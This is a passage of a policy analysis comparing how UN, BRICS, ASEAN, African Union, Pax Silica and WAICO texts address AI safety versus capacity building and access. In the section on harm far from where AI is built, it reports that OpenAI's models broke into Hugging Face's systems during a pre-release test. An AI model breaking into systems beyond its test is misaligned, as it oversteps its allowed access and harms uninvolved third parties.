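Speakers in Geneva saw this gap. eTrade for all quotes Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab: "One of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity." It also says that developing countries need help with evaluations, public purchasing standards and incident reporting. Listing these three needs in the UN texts would have made their capacity clauses cover safety too.

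Even well-chosen training has limits. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 11 to 64 during a two-year training course for regulators, so the trainees would finish facing a different problem from the one they had studied. Training also cannot teach a method for controlling highly autonomous systems if nobody has one. Capacity building can help a country deal with fraud, unsafe medical advice and attacks on its power grid, but the risk of loss of control depends on research and decisions in the few places that build frontier models.

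### Duties for those who build frontier AI

If two countries build nearly all the leading models, it seems odd to ask the other 191 to promise to make those models safe. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the Dialogue to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy, as a basic norm of AI governance. Under the 1992 climate convention, this principle means that all states share the problem, but those that did most to cause it and have the most resources to act should take the lead.

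The figures on computing power and models support the principle, as does the fact that only developers can test a model before release and decide not to release it. A duty on every state to test frontier models would have no practical effect in most of the world.

But the argument does not lead to putting capacity building first, because applied to AI it would give the builders a duty to prevent harm as well as a duty to help others. In the climate talks, developing countries demanded both, asking rich countries to cut their own emissions and to pay for clean energy elsewhere. The UN texts on AI contain fairly detailed provisions on helping other countries but almost nothing on the builders' duty to prevent harm. If responsibility lies with the United States and China, one would expect other governments to ask for strict safety clauses addressed to those two countries. The General Assembly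 is the natural place to ask, because both countries have a veto in the Security Council, which also met on AI in September 2026.

Developing countries have understandable reasons for not pressing harder. A government that depends on American chips or Chinese training has something to lose by criticizing either supplier. Because decisions require consensus, either supplier can also have the clause removed. These reasons concern bargaining power and have little to do with who should bear the duty.

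Open-weight models make it even harder to divide these duties. Anyone can download and change such a model, which appeals to developing countries because they can keep sensitive data at home and the developer cannot cut off their access. Resolution 79/325 makes open models one of the Dialogue's themes, and the organisers placed them under the heading of bridging divides. But the panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and "almost none" for open ones. Once an open model is released, much of the work of preventing misuse falls to the countries where people use it, whether or not their police and regulators are ready.

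### Harm in countries that build no models

All three arguments face the objection that AI can harm countries that do not build it. The panel considers the global South "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse because it has fewer means to withstand or repair the damage. For example, a scam in East Africa might use local languages and mobile money, and safeguards written for English-speaking users of bank cards could miss it. The panel also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes.

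AI failures can also cause harm far from where they start. In July 2026, during a test before release, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts other people's models. Hugging Face had no part in the test. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found the risks of frontier models more alarming after the breach. Hugging Face had engineers who could detect the intrusion, but a water utility in a poor country may not. An engineered pathogen would not be confined to the country whose model helped to design it.

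Part of the dispute is about the word "safety". At the meeting that Tewari and Hickok describe, many participants from the global South used it for harm that is already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of trust in institutions. They worried that a focus on frontier risks would push these problems aside. A government that shares this view could easily see the safety option on the UN's form as someone else's priority. Some of these harms fall outside the narrow definition of a safety risk, but that definition does cover fraud and deepfakes of children, which are serious problems now. Contrasting present harm in the South with future catastrophe in the North therefore oversimplifies the dispute.

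The objection shows that safety cannot wait until capacity is in place. It also strengthens the case for capacity, because a country that cannot keep danger out needs people who can recognise it and respond. A government could consistently put capacity first and also insist on a safety clause that names hazards. The UN texts put capacity first but include no such clause.

### What came out of Geneva

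The Dialogue gave safety more attention than the earlier texts had. Safety was one of its four themes, and IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, lists Guterres's four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Several participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues were fairly positive. They thought the panel had expanded the UN's account of AI beyond capacity building to include safety and security, and more than one saw the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance.

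The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- the promise of AI, provided that governments weigh its risks and build "capacity, not access alone"
- the divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular
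- cooperation between governments and other groups

Of Guterres's four priorities, the co-chairs gave capacity its own area. Safety appears as a condition on the first area and as protection for children, and red lines do not appear. The co-chairs were describing where delegations agreed, so safety may lack its own area because the large powers disagreed about it rather than because developing countries did not care. The American delegate, for example, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

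Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's approach deepens the concentration of power over AI that the panel describes. This is a fair warning when capacity building takes the form of access to AI. A ministry that learns to run its services on a foreign model in a foreign company's cloud gains skills but loses some of its freedom to refuse the model's next version.

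The Dialogue's second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The panel's first full report should be ready by then. The UN describes the Dialogue as a yearly event, but according to participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues, the Assembly has so far approved no session after this one, while the panel has a three-year mandate. Unless governments renew the Dialogue, the panel could have a report on the control of AI systems in 2028 and no meeting at which to present it.

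## Why BRICS, ASEAN and the African Union write about skills and industry

Many of the governments that put capacity building first at the UN also write AI texts in their own blocs. These blocs already have working groups, budgets and yearly meetings of ministers, most of them older than AI diplomacy. When leaders want a passage on AI, officials from the working groups draft it, and they propose what their ministries know how to do. A bloc that exists for trade or development therefore tends to treat AI as a matter of trade or development, even if no member objects to a clause on safety.

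### How a ministry shapes a clause

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how governments brought AI into diplomacy by adding it to the agendas of existing bodies and by creating new forums for AI alone. It groups AI with electricity and the steam engine, as technologies that affect nearly every area of activity. This breadth makes it easy to add AI to an existing agenda. An energy ministry can work on AI in power grids, and an education ministry on AI in classrooms, without new legal powers.

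An official in a telecommunications ministry who wants a clause on training network engineers can ask a colleague for help. A clause on loss of control, such as one on models that resist being switched off, is harder to include. She would need experts from outside the ministry, money her minister has not requested, and the consent of whichever ministry supervises AI developers, if there is one.

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. The experts surveyed and interviewed for the project listed legal authority, technical knowledge, political priority and shared interests among the main things missing for early action on catastrophic AI risks. The lack of political priority and shared interests would hold back even a body with a perfect mandate.

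If the mandate explanation is right, the AI clauses in a bloc's text should cover the same subjects as its ministries. Hazards should appear mainly where an existing body already deals with them, and the same governments should agree to different AI clauses in other forums.

### Who prepares the BRICS texts

India chaired BRICS in 2026, and its Department of Telecommunications led the working group on information and communication technologies (ICT), which met in Pune in August. According to Outlook Business' *AI, Digital Ecosystem Integration Discussed At BRICS Working Group Meeting In Pune* (2026), delegates worked from the chair's "Issues Note" and members' questionnaire answers and concept notes. They discussed AI alongside next-generation communications, connected factories and exposure to electromagnetic fields.

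A council also reviewed study groups on the same four subjects at the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. The institute works mainly on 5G and 6G, satellite networks, and AI and other new technologies for industry (Aulakh, 2026, *Brics nations support open, safe and interoperable ICT ecosystem*). Engineers who study mobile networks can say a good deal about AI in factories, but they have no particular reason to study whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

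The communications ministers met later the same week. Their agenda covered emerging technologies, digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as those for identity and payments), cybersecurity and capacity building, according to IANS's *India to host BRICS Communications Ministers meet to build resilient digital infrastructure* (2026). The telecommunications department had also been leading talks on proposed BRICS Capacity Building Centres.

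India has an AI safety institute, announced in January 2025, within the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The institute's staff may have commented on the BRICS drafts, but the department that led the ICT talks was not the one responsible for AI safety.

In May 2025 the industry ministers of BRICS (2025) backed a BRICS Centre for Industrial Competences, with the UN's industrial development agency as a partner, to teach the skills modern factories need. India joined in February 2026 at an event held by its commerce and industry ministry. *India joins BRICS Center for Industrial Competencies* describes it as a one-stop centre for manufacturers and small firms, so the leaders had a working institution to praise in their declaration.

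The foreign ministers reviewed all this in New Delhi in May 2026. Members disagreed about the war in Iran, so India could issue only a chair's statement. *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) lists start-ups, skills, small firms' access to finance, and digital infrastructure among India's priorities for innovation. The passage on AI, as Qazinform's *AI, cybercrime and submarine cables* (2026) summarises it, closely resembles the one that leaders adopted four months later. This suggests that members found little to dispute in the AI wording, even though they disagreed about the war.

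### The BRICS statement of 2025

BRICS leaders issued a separate document on AI, the *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in July 2025 because Brazil, which chaired BRICS that year, had made AI governance one of its priorities. The statement covers only non-military AI and has 21 titled paragraphs. The first three concern the central role of the UN, cooperation with companies and civil society, and each country's right to make its own rules. Most of the others deal with access, data, open models, jobs, education and the environment.

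Two paragraphs describe hazards that fit the narrow definition of a safety risk. In one, the leaders warn that realistic fake text, images and video could manipulate public opinion and incite unrest. In the other, they want developers to design AI systems so that people can detect and prevent misuse "such as fraud, computer attacks, cybercrimes, or data manipulation".

The leaders also wrote a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. They worry that a few actors could own AGI, which could "exacerbate inequalities and create new forms of technological dependence". They come closest to discussing loss of control in a separate promise to "prioritize human supervision" and keep ultimate authority with people, but they do not describe what could go wrong if supervision failed.

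The statement is at safety level 2 because it names misuse but sets up no body or procedure to deal with it. The leaders say only that they "will seek" an approach that includes developing tools to quickly flag disinformation, and they gave nobody the task, though a generous coder could argue that mentioning such tools merits level 3.

### The New Delhi Declaration of 2026

The declaration that BRICS leaders adopted on 12 September 2026 has 140 numbered paragraphs on subjects from UN reform to health. A report by the news agency PTI, published in Mint (2026), quotes the main sentence on AI in full. The table shows how each part of that sentence is coded.

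| Part of the AI passage | Subject | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an "immense opportunity" for growth and development | Benefits | 0 |
| "enhancing accessibility of AI resources" | Access | 0 |
| "ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability" | Safety as a general aim | 1 |
| "promoting energy efficiency of AI systems" | Energy | 0 |
| "fostering AI Science and Innovation" | Research | 0 |
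| "developing trustworthy AI technologies" | Approving adjective | 1 |
| "leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" | Development | 0 |
| "mitigating potential risks" | Safety as a general aim | 1 |
| Commitment to implement the 2025 statement | Earlier BRICS text | 1 |

The leaders do not name a risk anywhere in this passage. The last row is the most debatable because it refers to the 2025 statement, which names several. A coder who counted those risks could give the row level 2. However, most of that statement concerns access, sovereignty and development, and a government could claim to implement it without doing anything about misuse.

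Much of the sentence seems to come from India's AI Impact Summit, held seven months earlier. Five of the summit's seven themes reappear in it. The summit text did not contain the words "safety" or "risk", so somebody added both during the BRICS drafting. They were easy to add because the sentence assigns no task for either one.

The declaration mentions hazards elsewhere, under ICT, where the leaders call for concerted efforts against malicious software and the misuse of technology, including cybercrime, disinformation and deepfakes. Deepfakes are made with AI, so this clause brings the whole declaration to level 2.

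The follow-up to these concerns supports the mandate explanation. According to Mint, the leaders noted the role of a BRICS security working group in police cooperation and in exchanges between computer emergency teams. The Tribune (2026), relaying the news agency ANI, also mentions annual cyber exercises in the financial sector and an existing channel for sharing security information. These arrangements could help a bank during an AI-assisted attack, but cybersecurity officials had created them for attacks of any kind, and the leaders did not ask those involved to examine AI models. The declaration therefore does not reach level 3.

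### The clauses on firms and infrastructure

The industrial clauses are easier to act on. Abrar (2026), in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda*, lists several that already have an organisation or a host:

- The leaders welcomed a BRICS Incubator Network for start-ups.
- They welcomed an India Centre for BRICS Industrial Competencies, which complements an existing one in China.
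- They noted a new knowledge portal, which India's chairmanship built with the bloc's New Development Bank.

Some of these plans are tentative. Abrar describes a proposed Startup Innovation Fund as still "conceptual", and the leaders only "note the proposal" for a shared repository of digital public infrastructure. They support further talks on a submarine cable "on voluntary basis". Even these weaker clauses give officials a next step, such as finishing a study or choosing a host, while the phrase "mitigating potential risks" does not.

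The declaration also mentions a BRICS Risk Lab, which India offered to host. Abrar lists it among the proposals on financial infrastructure and places it at a financial centre in Gujarat, so it has no evident connection with dangerous AI models.

AI also appears under energy, industry, finance, intellectual property, education and health, according to The Tribune. This list of topics looks much like a list of ministries, as the mandate explanation predicts. The leaders mention using AI to manage power grids, help small manufacturers and prepare for health emergencies. In education, they support "safe, ethical and human-centred" use of AI, which is another clause at level 1.

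### ASEAN's guides and its safety network

ASEAN's digital ministers prepared its main AI texts. These ministers belong to the economic part of ASEAN, alongside the trade and finance ministers, and one of their aims is to let digital firms operate across the region without having to follow different rules in each country.

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which the ministers endorsed in February 2024, fits that aim. It is voluntary, it mainly addresses organisations that develop or use AI, and it excludes military uses. Security and safety together form one of its seven principles. A company that follows the guide decides how closely a person should supervise a system based on how likely and how severe harm would be. For example, it might let software recommend films unsupervised, but not refuse mortgages. For governments, the guide recommends training workers, supporting start-ups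 and investing in research.

In January 2025 the ministers added a second guide, which covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). It discusses deepfakes, false answers and fraud, and recommends testing, incident reporting and safety research. Both guides are at level 2. They describe hazards and sensible precautions, but governments and companies are free to ignore them.

The plan for an ASEAN AI Safety Network goes further. Malaysia promoted it while chairing ASEAN in 2025, and the leaders backed it at their summit in Kuala Lumpur that October. Governments and researchers would share knowledge about AI risks and help one another build expertise. The network has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to delay a model. The plan provisionally scores level 3 under the rule on specialised bodies, but level 1 would fit better if the network ends up offering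 only general courses on responsible AI.

The network's funding could determine which of the two it becomes. Under the ASEAN Charter, members pay equal shares of the secretariat's budget, so Laos pays as much as Singapore, and the total cannot rise far above what the poorest members will accept. A network that tests advanced models needs computing power and specialists who could earn far more at a company. It would probably have to rely on a host government, outside donors or staff lent by its richer members. It is unclear how much progress the network has made since the Kuala Lumpur summit.

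The network is evidence against a strict version of the mandate explanation, because ministers responsible for the digital economy supported a safety body despite their economic mandate.

This is less of a problem for a looser version of the explanation, in which the clauses in an agreement depend on which officials work on the subject. Singapore had designated an AI safety institute in 2024 and belonged to the international network of such institutes. Malaysia had opened a national AI office at the end of that year. By 2025, some ASEAN governments therefore employed people working on AI safety or on AI policy as a whole, who could propose a regional project and expect to take part in it. The project also involved sharing expertise without binding rules, which is the easiest form of cooperation for ASEAN.

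### The African Union's strategy and the Africa Declaration

African ministers for communication and ICT endorsed the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2024. The union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, approved it a month later. Within the African Union Commission, the department for infrastructure and energy handles digital policy, along with transport and power supply.

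Minimising risks is one of the strategy's five areas, alongside gaining the benefits of AI, building capabilities, attracting investment and cooperating with others. The strategy identifies disinformation, biased systems and harm to jobs and cultures as risks, and recommends technical standards for safety and security. It is at level 2, and disinformation is the clearest hazard under the narrow definition. It does not reach level 3 because it recommends that governments act but does not commit them to a particular procedure.

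The clauses on capabilities cover data, computing power, skills and research. The African Union can organise work in these areas, and its partners like to fund it. Their preferences matter because outside donors finance much of the union's programme budget.

Another part of the African Union, the Peace and Security Council, deals with conflicts between and within African states. It discussed AI in June 2024 and again in March 2025, and treated it as a matter of armed conflict and security. Two bodies backed by largely the same member governments noticed different dangers because they had different duties, which strongly supports the mandate explanation.

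The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* has a less direct link to the African Union. Dozens of governments backed it in April 2025 at a summit Rwanda hosted in Kigali. As Natorski notes, they recognised AI's "transformative potential" and the "exponential pace" at which it is developing and spreading. They aimed for more African talent, better data, more computing power on the continent, and a 60-billion-dollar fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic money. The declaration mentions risks and trustworthy AI but does not single out a frontier hazard, so it is at level 1.

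The governments named a target for the fund but did not pay in the money. Officials can still take that figure to investors and development banks, whereas a general wish for safe AI gives them nothing comparable to present.

A region that has an AI framework still has to decide what to put in it. Ebner and colleagues contrast the African Union, which has a regional AI framework, with Latin America, which does not. They conclude that cooperation is most feasible in the near future on capacity building, incident reporting and a shared list of risks. Incident reporting would suit the African Union because communications ministries in many countries already collect reports of network failures and cyberattacks. These ministries could add failures of AI systems without first learning to test a frontier model.

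### The safety levels compared

| Text | Main preparatory body or host | Safety level | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS statement on AI governance, July 2025 | Brazil, as chair | 2 | Fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 | India, as chair, with the ICT and industry groups | 2; the AI passage alone is at 1 | Deepfakes |
| ASEAN guide, February 2024 | Digital ministers | 2 | Attacks on AI systems, deepfakes, fraud |
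| ASEAN guide on generative AI, January 2025 | Digital ministers | 2 | Deepfakes, false answers, fraud |
| Plan for an ASEAN AI Safety Network, October 2025 | Malaysia, as chair, with the digital ministers | 3, provisionally | Those the network will study |
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | ICT ministers | 2 | Disinformation |
| Africa Declaration, April 2025 | Rwanda, as host | 1 | None specific |

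These texts address safety to some extent, and several score higher on it than the summit statements from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. They concentrate on fraud, fakes and faulty systems, which communications ministries and consumer agencies already deal with. The ASEAN network is the exception, because the hazards it covers depend on what its members ask it to study.

### Whether the lack of frontier developers explains the pattern

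A rival explanation is that few companies in these blocs build frontier models, so a rule on such models would bind almost nobody inside them. Governments would instead write about what they can influence, such as schools, factories and hospitals' AI purchases. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) starts from the similar fact that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms".

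This explanation is convincing for the African Union, because its members have no frontier developer to supervise. It works less well for ASEAN, which has no frontier developer either but produced the only plan in the table for a specialised safety body. A country can have good reasons to study models it imports, just as a country without an aircraft industry still inspects aircraft.

A further difficulty is that five BRICS members (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates) accepted the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "catastrophic harm" in 2023. So did Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from the African Union, and Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore from ASEAN. Most of these countries had no frontier developer then either. They were willing to name frontier hazards when a host who cared about the subject put them in a draft, which suggests that the forum matters. The comparison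 is imperfect because Bletchley came before most of the bloc texts, and safety lost ground in other forums in the meantime.

BRICS includes China, one of the two countries that build nearly all the leading models. A BRICS clause on testing frontier models would therefore bind some of the world's most important developers, so a lack of developers to bind cannot explain why there is no such clause.

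A modified version of the argument might still work. Such a clause would apply almost entirely to China, which could block it because BRICS decides by consensus. China doesn't object to naming hazards as such, since the September 2025 version of its own AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about weapons. But it may not want a rule that binds Chinese companies but not American ones, which are outside BRICS. No public account of the BRICS talks shows that China rejected such a clause, or that anyone proposed one.

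Comparing the drafts could show which of the two explanations is right. If China blocked a frontier clause, an early draft should contain one that later disappears. If the mandate explanation is right, telecommunications and industry officials never wrote one. The May 2026 document already had the mild wording used in September, which slightly favours the mandate explanation, although China could have made its views known before May.

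The mandate explanation also has weaknesses. BRICS has no founding treaty that limits it to economics, and its members list political and security cooperation as the first of the bloc's three pillars. Governments that considered frontier risks urgent could have given AI to a security group, or created a new one, instead of sending the subject to telecommunications officials.

People outside the ministries also favour development. In October 2026, representatives of the BRICS parliaments met in New Delhi and supported "equitable access to AI for the Global South", according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). The science academies of the BRICS countries chose AI for sustainable development as the theme of their joint statement. Neither group had a telecommunications budget to defend, which suggests that ministries strengthen an existing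 preference for development more than they create it. The division of work among ministries most clearly affects the details, because it determines which promises come with an office, a budget and a contact person.

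## How rivalry between the United States and China turns agreements into offers of access

American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading AI models, and each government wants other countries to depend on its side's technology. In 2026 the United States enlarged Pax Silica, a coalition for secure AI supply chains, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Both countries offer their partners access to technology, money or skills, but neither has made a specific safety duty a prominent part of its offer. That September, however, the two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI.

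### What a sponsor can keep for its members

Chips, models, finance and training are what economists call club goods, because a supplier can refuse them to outsiders. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a public good, because it also benefits countries that did nothing to bring it about. A government can therefore stay out of a safety agreement and still get most of the benefit, but if it wants chips it has to join the club that supplies them.

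Suppose that membership gives a country access worth *A* a year, and that a safety duty costs it *c*. By complying, the country prevents losses of *d* across the world, of which it would have suffered a share *s*. Joining is then worth

*A* − *c* + *sd*

Suppose *A* is 50 million dollars, *c* is 5 million, *d* is 20 million and *s* is 1 per cent. Membership is then worth 45.2 million with the duty and 50 million without it. A rival sponsor that offers the same access and no duty will win the member unless the first sponsor adds 4.8 million in access. These figures are invented, but they show why a sponsor competing for members would emphasize access.

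The argument has a gap, because a duty to test frontier models places almost no burden on a country with no company that builds them, so *c* may be close to zero for most members. The burden would fall on the sponsor's own industry. A testing rule in Pax Silica would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, and a testing rule in WAICO would do the reverse. Sponsors may therefore omit such rules more to protect their own companies than to avoid scaring off members.

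Help with safety can also be a club good, because a sponsor could reserve test results, early warnings of incidents and evaluation software for its members, much as it reserves chips. Competition for members makes safety duties unattractive, but sponsors could still offer these services.

### American policy since 2025

Kraus notes that under President Biden, the United States promoted a political declaration on the military use of AI and agreed with China to limit AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. President Trump's administration focused first on the harm that rules could do. In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that restrictions would paralyse an exceptionally promising technology, and he wanted other countries to choose the United States as their partner in adopting AI.

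The White House set out the policy in its AI Action Plan five months later. The plan said that "too many" international efforts on AI governance had "advocated for burdensome regulations", and it criticised vague codes of conduct. It also proposed exporting American hardware, models, software, applications and standards as a package to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan warned that those countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States failed to meet their demand, which is very close to the reasoning in the formula.

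Rivalry with China better explains what the administration added to its agreements than what it removed. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and a wider resistance to foreign regulation of American technology companies. Either could have led the administration to remove safety clauses even if China had no AI industry.

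The administration took some steps to address dangerous models at home. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. The order rules out mandatory licences. By then, the renamed American AI safety institute also had testing agreements with five leading companies. American officials therefore had some practical experience of testing that they could have drawn on in an agreement with allies.

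### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, eight countries joined the United States at the first summit. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the declaration, but the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates did not. The signatories promised to keep the AI industry supplied and to respond jointly to practices such as overproduction and dumping. KBS World says the United States wants to build a supply chain led by itself and its allies to counter China.

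Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) lists reducing coercive dependencies, investing jointly and protecting sensitive technologies among the declaration's aims. Neither account mentions harm by AI systems, so the declaration appears to be at safety level 0.

Pax Silica also responds to China's own power to withhold supplies. China refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted in Al Bayan's *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة* (2026). A country that joins Pax Silica for access to American chips may also have mines, ports or money that the other members can use. The United Arab Emirates, which joined after the first summit, runs ports around the world and is developing a large AI campus with the United States in Abu Dhabi.

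Ten more partners joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories, including the European Union. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which drew more governments than the supply-chain coalition. Tanner and colleagues describe the statement as an alignment on a "pro-growth approach to AI".

Five days after the summit, the State Department invited bids for money from a new Pax Fund, which reuses part of an American semiconductor budget. It expected to sign three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The money would pay for a digital platform that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speeds their shipment. Ports and customs authorities in Panama, which had joined Pax Silica only days before the invitation, are to try the platform first.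 Other Pax Silica economies will follow if the trial works. Faster customs clearance is a club good because a government can give it to some shipments and deny it to others.

### What the San Francisco Declaration protects

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text with the State Department's introduction. The word "security" appears 13 times in the declaration, and "safety" does not appear.

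The signatories say that sensitive technology and critical infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technology includes the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need. The signatories fear that hostile actors could steal or acquire it and gain a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications networks, energy systems and digital platforms, which someone could disrupt, control or spy on.

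Nearly all the dangers in the declaration are outside threats to the technology, such as a thief copying a chip design or a hostile state taking over a port. The declaration contains nothing about a model that breaks out of a test or gives someone instructions for a weapon. Israel's government also read the declaration as a way to protect technology. *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, published by Israel National News, reports that a central objective is to prevent the leakage of sensitive knowledge.

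The declaration is at level 0 under the rule on doubtful cases. The signatories mention the "unauthorized transfer or misuse" of sensitive technologies, which a generous coder could read as a reference to misused AI models (level 1), but they define sensitive technologies by their role in supply chains. Preventing theft can also reduce a safety risk, since a criminal who steals a model can remove its safeguards, but the signatories do not make that connection.

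The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department's introduction proposes five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of "SI" in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- "SI security and resilience"

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Pax Silica is most likely to address safety through the last group. Its members could compare tests of dangerous models or discuss how to guard data centres. The group's title fits both activities, and the declaration does not name the group or give it a task.

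A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence". With that sentence, the drafters settled the kind of dispute over terms that APEC's members had later that week.

The lack of safety content does not mean the signatories were unable to agree on hazards. Three years earlier, all ten except Qatar had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "catastrophic" harm, although the United States did so under another president.

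Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary who convened the San Francisco meeting, said Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to A News, which cited the Financial Times.

### From China's initiative of 2023 to WAICO

China started with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a text that needed no other country's consent. It published the initiative in October 2023 and later submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). In the opening, China asked countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security). It also warned of misuse by terrorists and organised criminals and proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk. The initiative is at level 2.

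China released a 13-point action plan at its World AI Conference in July 2025 and proposed WAICO the same day. The plan opens by calling AI an "international public good", in the translation given by Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One point covers safety, including risk testing and sharing information about threats. Others promise help with infrastructure, data and skills, particularly for the global South.

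Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the agreement is meant to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Here "safe" is one of three approving adjectives, which is typical of level 1.

The RCC, a body for cooperation on communications among former Soviet states, gives a more practical summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It lists three objectives for the organisation: wider cooperation, greater access to AI technologies and services, and the promotion of "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" solutions. The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software.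 Of the three objectives, only safety has no obvious counterpart among these functions.

Kazakhstan's summary of the draft agreement goes slightly further. According to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), members would work out common approaches to the "safe development" of AI, for civilian purposes only. This is still a general aim, and none of these summaries mentions a body that tests models or a procedure for dealing with accidents. Level 1 is provisional because the agreement's detailed articles could provide for either, and harmonised standards could cover testing methods.

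The members gave access and markets as their reasons for joining. Kazakhstan expected membership to increase its AI capacity, narrow the technology gap and provide a platform for exchanging good practice. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, said membership would help promote Russian AI products and expertise abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026).

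The next day, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). InfoCom reported that he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, which is fewer than 40 for each member of the Group of 77 if shared equally. The offer only partly fits the club explanation, because Xi made it to developing countries in general, not just to those that had signed.

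In the same speech Xi called for greater awareness of risks and for AI to remain under human control. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, probably a reference to American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia reported that it had effectively lost the Chinese market for data-centre chips. Xi's offer gives countries that depend on American technology a possible alternative if Washington withdraws its supply.

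American supply can be unreliable. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the summit briefing with Tanner and others, argued in July 2026 that an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

WAICO has more legal weight than Pax Silica because its founding agreement is a treaty. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), making China the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but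 it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to the decree.

### Members of one camp, both or neither

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | Treaty |
| Signatories | 24 by June 2026 | 29 in July 2026, later 38 |
| Main offer | Supply chains, investment, faster shipment | Access to AI, standards, open-source software, skills |
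| Safety level | 0 | 1, provisionally |
| BRICS members | India, United Arab Emirates | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa |
| Bletchley countries | At least 12 of 28 | At least 4 of 28 |

WAICO's founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the entertainment site Supercar Blondie, matches those counts. Later signatories included Brunei and Vietnam, so at least seven of ASEAN's 11 members are now in WAICO, while Singapore joined Pax Silica instead.

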